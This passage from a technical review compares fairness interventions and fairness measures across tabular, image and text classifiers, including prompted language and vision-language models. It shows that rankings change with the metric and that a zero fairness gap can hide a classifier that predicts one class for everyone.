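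OxonFair's results on the benchmark's other datasets also depend on the measure. On Waterbirds, it had the highest accuracy of any method, 90.3 per cent, and cut the equalized odds gap from 33.5 to 5.0 points. On Facet, where the task is to tell whether a face is visible, it raised accuracy by half a point but widened the equalized odds gap from 3.5 to 16.6 points.

The most impressive result, on HAM10000, may be misleading. OxonFair reduced the equalized odds gap from 11.8 to 0.7 points with no loss of AUC, and the demographic parity gap was also 0.7. If both groups have the same error rates, then

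$$\Delta_{\text{DP}}=|\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}|\times|\text{difference in base rates}|$$

Suppose malignant lesions are 15 percentage points more common among the older patients. Both gaps could then be this small only if the classifier flagged malignant lesions just a few points more often than benign ones, which would make it nearly useless. AUC would not show this because it doesn't depend on the cut-off. The benchmark doesn't report how many malignant cases the adjusted model caught, so we can't tell whether this happened.

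### Rankings that change with the measure

Delaney and colleagues measured the same CelebA models in several ways. The table shows averages over the 14 gender-independent attributes, and its last column uses groups defined by both gender and label. Domain-discriminative training lets a network learn about gender, then removes gender's correlation with the label when the network classifies a photograph.

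| Method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.1 | 16.5 | 64.1 |
| Adversarial | 92.7 | 19.6 | 72.3 |
| Domain-discriminative | 93.0 | 14.6 | 76.5 |
| Domain-independent | 92.6 | 7.8 | 71.2 |
| OxonFair, set for equal opportunity | 92.8 | 3.2 | 72.3 |
| OxonFair, set for the worst group | 90.9 | 3.5 | 85.8 |

Adversarial training had the widest gap, but on the worst group it beat domain-independent training and tied with the first version of OxonFair. A model can improve on its worst group by finding more positives among both men and women, which may leave the gap between them unchanged or widen it. Among the methods that didn't target the worst group directly, domain-discriminative training did best on that group for all three types of attribute, though its equal opportunity gap was always several times as wide as OxonFair's.

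A third test changes the order again. Delaney and colleagues lowered each method's cut-off until it found at least 75 per cent of the positives in both gender groups, then compared accuracy over 26 attributes. OxonFair reached 87.3 per cent, domain-independent training 86.2, plain training 84.5 and adversarial training 82.4. Adversarial training is therefore worse than plain training on this measure but better on worst-group accuracy, so a study that reported only one of the two could recommend either method.

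Yang and colleagues found a more general conflict between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given label that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share for any label. Across the models they trained on several datasets, including CheXpert, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision.

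Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. With a strict cut-off, a model flags 50 of them and 20 healthy people. It is right about only half of the sick patients, but 71 per cent of its warnings are correct. With a laxer cut-off, it flags 85 sick patients and 180 healthy people. It is now right about 85 per cent of the sick and 80 per cent of the healthy, but only 32 per cent of its warnings are correct.

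Methods that balance classes or groups often make this kind of change, so they do well in studies that rank by worst-group accuracy and badly in studies that count false alarms. On a comment site, this change would catch more abuse but also remove more harmless comments.

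## Do the findings hold for large pretrained models?

Most of the methods described so far act on a classifier trained for one task. Many teams now instead take a large model that a company has already trained on web text or images, describe the task in a written instruction called a prompt, and use the model's answer as the classification. The prompt may include no labelled examples (zero-shot) or a few (few-shot).

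Users who only prompt a model can't use many fairness methods. They can't reweight its training data or add a penalty to its training loss. Per-group thresholds need scores, but many commercial services return only a written answer. When Xian and colleagues tested GPT-4o, OpenAI revealed the probabilities of only the 20 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). Users can get rough scores by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or by asking the model for a rating. Test data is also harder to trust. The Adult dataset has been public since 1996, so a model may have seen its rows and labels during pretraining.

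The models in these tests are older or smaller than the most capable ones of late 2026, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what newer models can do.

### Vision-language models on faces

Tan and colleagues extended their image benchmark to twelve vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. They also tested CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture. On CelebA, they asked the vision-language models whether the person had wavy hair and allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers. The table compares five of the prompted models with the ResNet-18 network they had trained on CelebA without a fairness method.

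| Model, CelebA wavy hair | Accuracy | Worse-served group | Accuracy gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained ResNet-18 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 6.8 | 18.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.7 | 80.5 | 7.6 | 15.2 |
| CLIP | 74.1 | 67.4 | 16.0 | 16.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.0 | 72.2 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 68.8 | 66.0 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 44.8 | 32.7 | 20.8 | 2.6 |

Gemma 3 27B had a smaller accuracy gap between the groups than the trained network, but it was about 12 points less accurate for the worse-served group and 14 points less accurate for the better-served group. Replacing the trained network with Gemma would therefore be levelling down. About 68 per cent of the photographs are labelled "not wavy", so a model that always predicted "not wavy" would come within six points of Gemma's accuracy.

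LLaVA had the smallest equalized odds gap and by far the lowest accuracy. Given how common wavy hair is among men and women in CelebA, its figures are consistent with a model that answers "yes" for nearly nine in ten wavy-haired people and about three-quarters of everyone else. Such a model would treat men and women alike mainly because its answers would depend little on whether a person's hair was wavy.

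Some of the prompted model's lower accuracy may come from the labels. A network trained on them learns the annotators' idea of wavy hair, while a prompted model uses whatever standard it learned in pretraining.

Prompting did better where the bias came from the training set. On Waterbirds, Qwen2.5-VL 72B reached 92.4 per cent accuracy with an equalized odds gap of 6.0 points, compared with 85.6 per cent and 33.5 points for the trained network. Unlike that network, Qwen had not been trained on a set of pictures in which waterbirds nearly always appear against water. On UTKFace, Gemma 3 27B recognized gender more accurately than the trained network for both racial groups and had a smaller gap.

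Tan and colleagues tested these models on five datasets. Across the five, the small trained network averaged 79.9 per cent accuracy, with an average accuracy gap of 3.4 points. None of the twelve vision-language models was as accurate, and only three had a smaller gap.

Tan and colleagues conclude that switching model families affects fairness much more than choosing a larger model. In their averages, larger models were not consistently fairer. The accuracy gap grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points between the smallest and largest LLaVA models, and among the Qwen models the middle size had the widest gap. But in the Gemma family, the gap fell from 10.5 points with 4 billion parameters to 2.1 with 12 billion, a change as large as most of the differences between families.

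They also tried two methods for reducing bias in CLIP, FairerCLIP and SFID, and judged that neither solved the problem. FairerCLIP changed little. SFID cut the equalized odds gap from 16.3 to 4.3 points on CelebA and from 26.0 to 4.4 on Waterbirds, losing about two points of accuracy each time, but it widened the gap from 10.1 to 14.1 on the skin images in Fitzpatrick17k. The vision-language models are missing from the skin tests because they gave no calibrated probabilities for computing AUC.

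### Fairness built into a tabular model

Tabular foundation models are pretrained networks that take a whole table of labelled rows as input and predict the labels of new rows without further training. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* adds fairness to the pretraining of a model called FairTFM.

The researchers pretrain FairTFM entirely on artificial tables. For each one, they pick a column at random, remove it from the ordinary inputs and treat it as the sensitive attribute. If the column holds continuous numbers, they cut it into groups at random points. They then split the rows into a context set, for which the model receives both labels and groups, and a query set, for which it receives neither. One output head predicts each query row's label *y* and another predicts its group *s*. The loss adds the two errors:

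$$L = \text{CE}(\hat y, y) + \lambda\,\text{CE}(\hat s, s)$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. Training adjusts the second head to predict the group as accurately as possible. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of that head's error signal before it reaches the rest of the network, so the network learns features that make the group hard to predict. A bank would mark gender as the sensitive column in its past records for training, but would not need a new applicant's gender to use the finished model.

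On 120 census tasks (five prediction problems, three sensitive attributes and eight states), FairTFM improved the fairness measures by 32 to 75 per cent relative to TabPFNv2.5, the strongest ordinary model of this type, but reduced accuracy by 2 to 11 per cent. The two models differ in size and design as well as in fairness training. A closer comparison is with nanoTabPFN, which has the same basic network and training data as FairTFM but no fairness component. FairTFM was fairer than nanoTabPFN too. It also improved fairness on 12 non-census tasks.

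A classifier trained to predict the sensitive attribute from nanoTabPFN's internal features had an AUC of 0.75. With FairTFM's strongest setting, the AUC was 0.54, close to guessing.

Gradient reversal is a form of adversarial debiasing, which did poorly in most earlier tests on tables, faces and comments. One possible reason FairTFM did better is that it was trained on a huge variety of artificial tables instead of against an adversary on a single dataset. But the main comparisons tested it only against exponentiated gradient and two pre-processing methods, not against per-group thresholds, the strongest method on tables. Exponentiated gradient did better than FairTFM on equalized odds and equal opportunity when the groups were defined by age.

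### Language models on census rows

A general language model can also classify the rows of a table if someone writes them out as text, such as "age is 39, education is Bachelors". *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of making such prompts fairer with eight conventional fairness methods on Adult, COMPAS and a table of credit card customers. Most of the prompting methods control which 16 labelled examples go into the prompt. The table shows some of the results for men and women on Adult.

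| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional models, plain | 84.9 | 18.1 | 9.6 |
| Conventional models, correlation tuning | 84.5 | 13.3 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 76.8 | 26.2 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5, no examples | 83.3 | 26.2 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5, selected examples | 82.7 | 16.3 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 87.1 | 16.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned, FairMask | 86.7 | 13.3 | 1.6 |

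The choice of examples strongly affected GPT-5's results. The "selected examples" are all high-earning women, chosen by a search for sets that give accurate and fair predictions. They cut GPT-5's equal opportunity gap by three-quarters and lowered its accuracy by less than a point. Even with them, GPT-5 only roughly matched plain conventional models, which are far cheaper to run.

Li and colleagues conclude that conventional methods clearly beat prompting, and they found the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. But their main figures average over all eight prompting methods, including one that deliberately mislabels some of the examples. That method lowered GPT-5's accuracy on Adult to 53.6 per cent when groups were defined by race. A user would choose the best prompt, so the averages overstate the disadvantage of prompting.

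The last two rows of the table show that methods designed for tabular data can still work when the model is a language model. Fine-tuning uses a training set, so pre-processing is possible again. Correlation tuning weakens the links between the sensitive attribute and the rest of the data, while FairMask adjusts the sensitive column. On COMPAS, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had an equal opportunity gap of 61.8 points by race. Applying correlation tuning to the training data before fine-tuning reduced the gap to 5.1 points, and balanced accuracy fell by less than a point. All the fine-tuning results come from a single split of each dataset, so small differences, such as the one between 1.6 and 2.8 points on Adult, mean little.

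Earlier studies had reported better results for prompting. Li and colleagues attribute those results to test sets with equal numbers from every combination of group and label. When they replaced these with random samples of the Adult dataset, the demographic parity gap more than doubled on average. Much of that increase comes from the change in sampling, because a balanced test set removes the difference in base rates between groups that normally contributes to the gap.

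The equal opportunity gap doesn't depend on base rates, and between men and women it barely changed, from 9.3 points on the balanced sets to 8.9 on the random ones. For race it rose from 9.0 to 17.2, but a random sample of 512 rows contains only about 11 high earners who aren't white, so the rise could easily be noise.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Chen, Tang and Storer, 2026), GPT-4o and Gemini wrote decision programs for tables such as Adult. A program counted as biased if changing only a protected attribute, such as sex, altered the decision for more than 10 per cent of people. Biased programs remained common after the researchers added worked examples, step-by-step reasoning or a second model to review the code.

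### Language models as toxicity classifiers

Google is closing Perspective, its toxicity-scoring service, at the end of 2026, and language models are likely to take over much of its work. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) used Claude Haiku 5.5 to label 1.25 million Civil Comments posts, giving it the question the original crowd raters answered. Haiku labelled 22 per cent of the posts toxic, compared with 7.6 per cent by majority vote of the raters.

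Many of the extra flags were on comments that address somebody directly. Among comments the raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12 per cent of those without "you" or a similar word and 51 per cent of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 per cent respectively. This pattern could produce unequal error rates between social groups. If discussions of one religion contain more direct replies than discussions of another, their false positive rates will differ even if the model has no bias about religion.

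Yue and Vance also asked Haiku for a rating from 0 to 100, which let them set a cut-off for flagging comments. They chose the cut-off at which Haiku flagged as many comments as the crowd did, and did the same for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five open models. A single cut-off for all comments can correct how many a model flags overall, but not which ones it misjudges. Each model still flagged harmless comments with at least four such words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as harmless comments with none.

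For bias by identity, the cleanest test is by Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They used 421 sentence patterns from HateCheck, a published test set, each filled in for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each group *g*, they calculated the excess error

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\Big(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h\neq g} e_{th}\Big)$$

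where *T* is the set of patterns and *e_tg* is 1 if the model misclassifies pattern *t* when it mentions group *g*, and 0 otherwise. Since the wording is otherwise the same, any excess must come from the identity.

A September 2026 test of DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash found that all four had a balanced accuracy above 95 per cent. But Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' written explanations suggest why. Hy4 missed 30 patterns for women that it caught for at least one other group. In 22 of these, it described the statement about women as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual, but described a matching statement about another group as an attack on a protected group.

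Differences in false positives mostly disappeared in this test. In HateCheck as a whole, they came largely from reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes for only some groups.

Tests that use different statements for each group are harder to interpret, because some of the differences in results may come from the statements themselves. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, caught 85 per cent of hateful statements about religion and 73 per cent of those about sexuality. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful statements about gay people but also flagged 508 that weren't hateful, some of them compliments. On Jigsaw comments, *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) found the largest demographic parity gaps for sexual orientation. Differences between the statements don't easily explain why Perspective flagged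 compliments.

### Asking a model to be fair

The simplest intervention is to ask for fairness in the prompt. *Prompt Fairness* (2025), for example, writes out Adult rows as prose and instructs the model to treat gender and race as inaccessible. Even if the model followed this instruction perfectly, the effect would only be the same as deleting those two columns, which does little to improve fairness on Adult.

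Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The models still missed hateful statements about women as often as before. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and one model missed more hateful statements about them than before.

*When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called FairToT, which swaps different identities into a sentence and asks a language model how likely each version is to be hateful. If the scores differ too much, the method prompts the model again with all the versions together and an instruction to keep their scores within 0.02 of each other. In the paper's example, scores of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 become 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73.

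Ren and colleagues report smaller differences between groups, but they measure fairness by how much the scores vary, which they also prompt the model to minimize. Equal scores are also wrong when a sentence is hateful about one group but harmless or meaningless about another.

The published rule for when to correct a sentence also seems too strict. It combines the variance of that sentence's scores with a measure of variation across all sentences, and corrects only if the result reaches 0.35. The scores in the example have a variance of about 0.006, which contributes only 0.013 to the total. Variation across the other sentences would have to be implausibly large for the total to reach 0.35.

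### When a zero gap means a useless model

*FAIR_XAI* (Chiang, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested two small vision-language models, Qwen2-VL (2 billion parameters) and Phi-3.5-Vision (4.2 billion), on predicting whether a person was depressed. The models received transcripts of recorded interviews and measurements of voice and facial movement, not the video itself.

In one experiment, Chiang and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of each model, with a penalty for relying on features that correlate with gender. The equal opportunity gap between men and women fell to zero because both classifiers predicted "not depressed" for everyone. They were still 69.6 per cent accurate, since 39 of the 56 people in the test set weren't depressed, but they missed all 17 who were.

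The paper also tested a prompt that told the models to ignore gender and race, apply consistent standards and explain their reasoning. With this prompt, Qwen2-VL had an equal opportunity gap of zero, which the paper describes as perfect. The gap was also zero without the prompt, because Qwen2-VL predicted depression for nearly everyone (54 of the 56 people without the prompt and 55 with it). For Phi-3.5-Vision, the prompt widened the gap from 6.9 to 9.7 points and lowered accuracy from 80 to 68 per cent.

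The same problem occurs with tables. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found negligible racial gaps when small language models classified Adult rows without examples, but the models were only guessing. Adding examples made them more accurate and introduced a gap. On COMPAS, they gave every defendant the same prediction. One of Li and colleagues' fine-tuned models came close to giving everyone the same prediction on Adult, with a demographic parity gap between men and women of 1.7 points and a balanced accuracy of 57 per cent. A constant prediction scores 50 per cent on balanced accuracy, so reporting balanced accuracy beside the gap would reveal most such cases.

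### One model on all three kinds of data

No published study appears to have tested one pretrained model with one fairness intervention on tables, images and text. Xian and colleagues come closest, having applied the same procedure to Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o on tabular data (Adult, a folktables income task and COMPAS) and text (short biographies and Civil Comments).

Xian and colleagues use the language model to summarize each example in a few numbers. They use one prompt to predict the label, such as whether a comment is toxic, and others to predict the group, such as which religion it mentions. They collect the probabilities of the possible answers, correct them using labelled examples, and pass them to an ordinary fairness algorithm. They tried a post-processing method, the MinDiff penalty and a method that trains under fairness constraints. These generally gave a better trade-off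 between accuracy and fairness than plain predictions, on both tables and text. A conventional fairness method can therefore help on both even when a closed model makes the underlying predictions.

The procedure is most useful when labelled data is scarce. On Adult, it beat fairness methods trained on the original columns only when there were fewer than about 1,000 labelled examples. Asking for the group usually helped too, as the results from two-headed networks on faces would suggest. COMPAS was an exception, probably because the models could barely infer race from the other columns. On Civil Comments, leaving out the question about religion did no harm either.

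Researchers have tested Gemma 3 27B on all three kinds of data, but Tan and colleagues ran it on faces without a fairness intervention, so the results can't be combined. Because Gemma accepts images, researchers could prompt it about wavy hair and perceived gender in CelebA photographs, then pass the probabilities to the same fairness algorithms that Xian and colleagues used on census rows and comments. That would hold both the model and the method constant.
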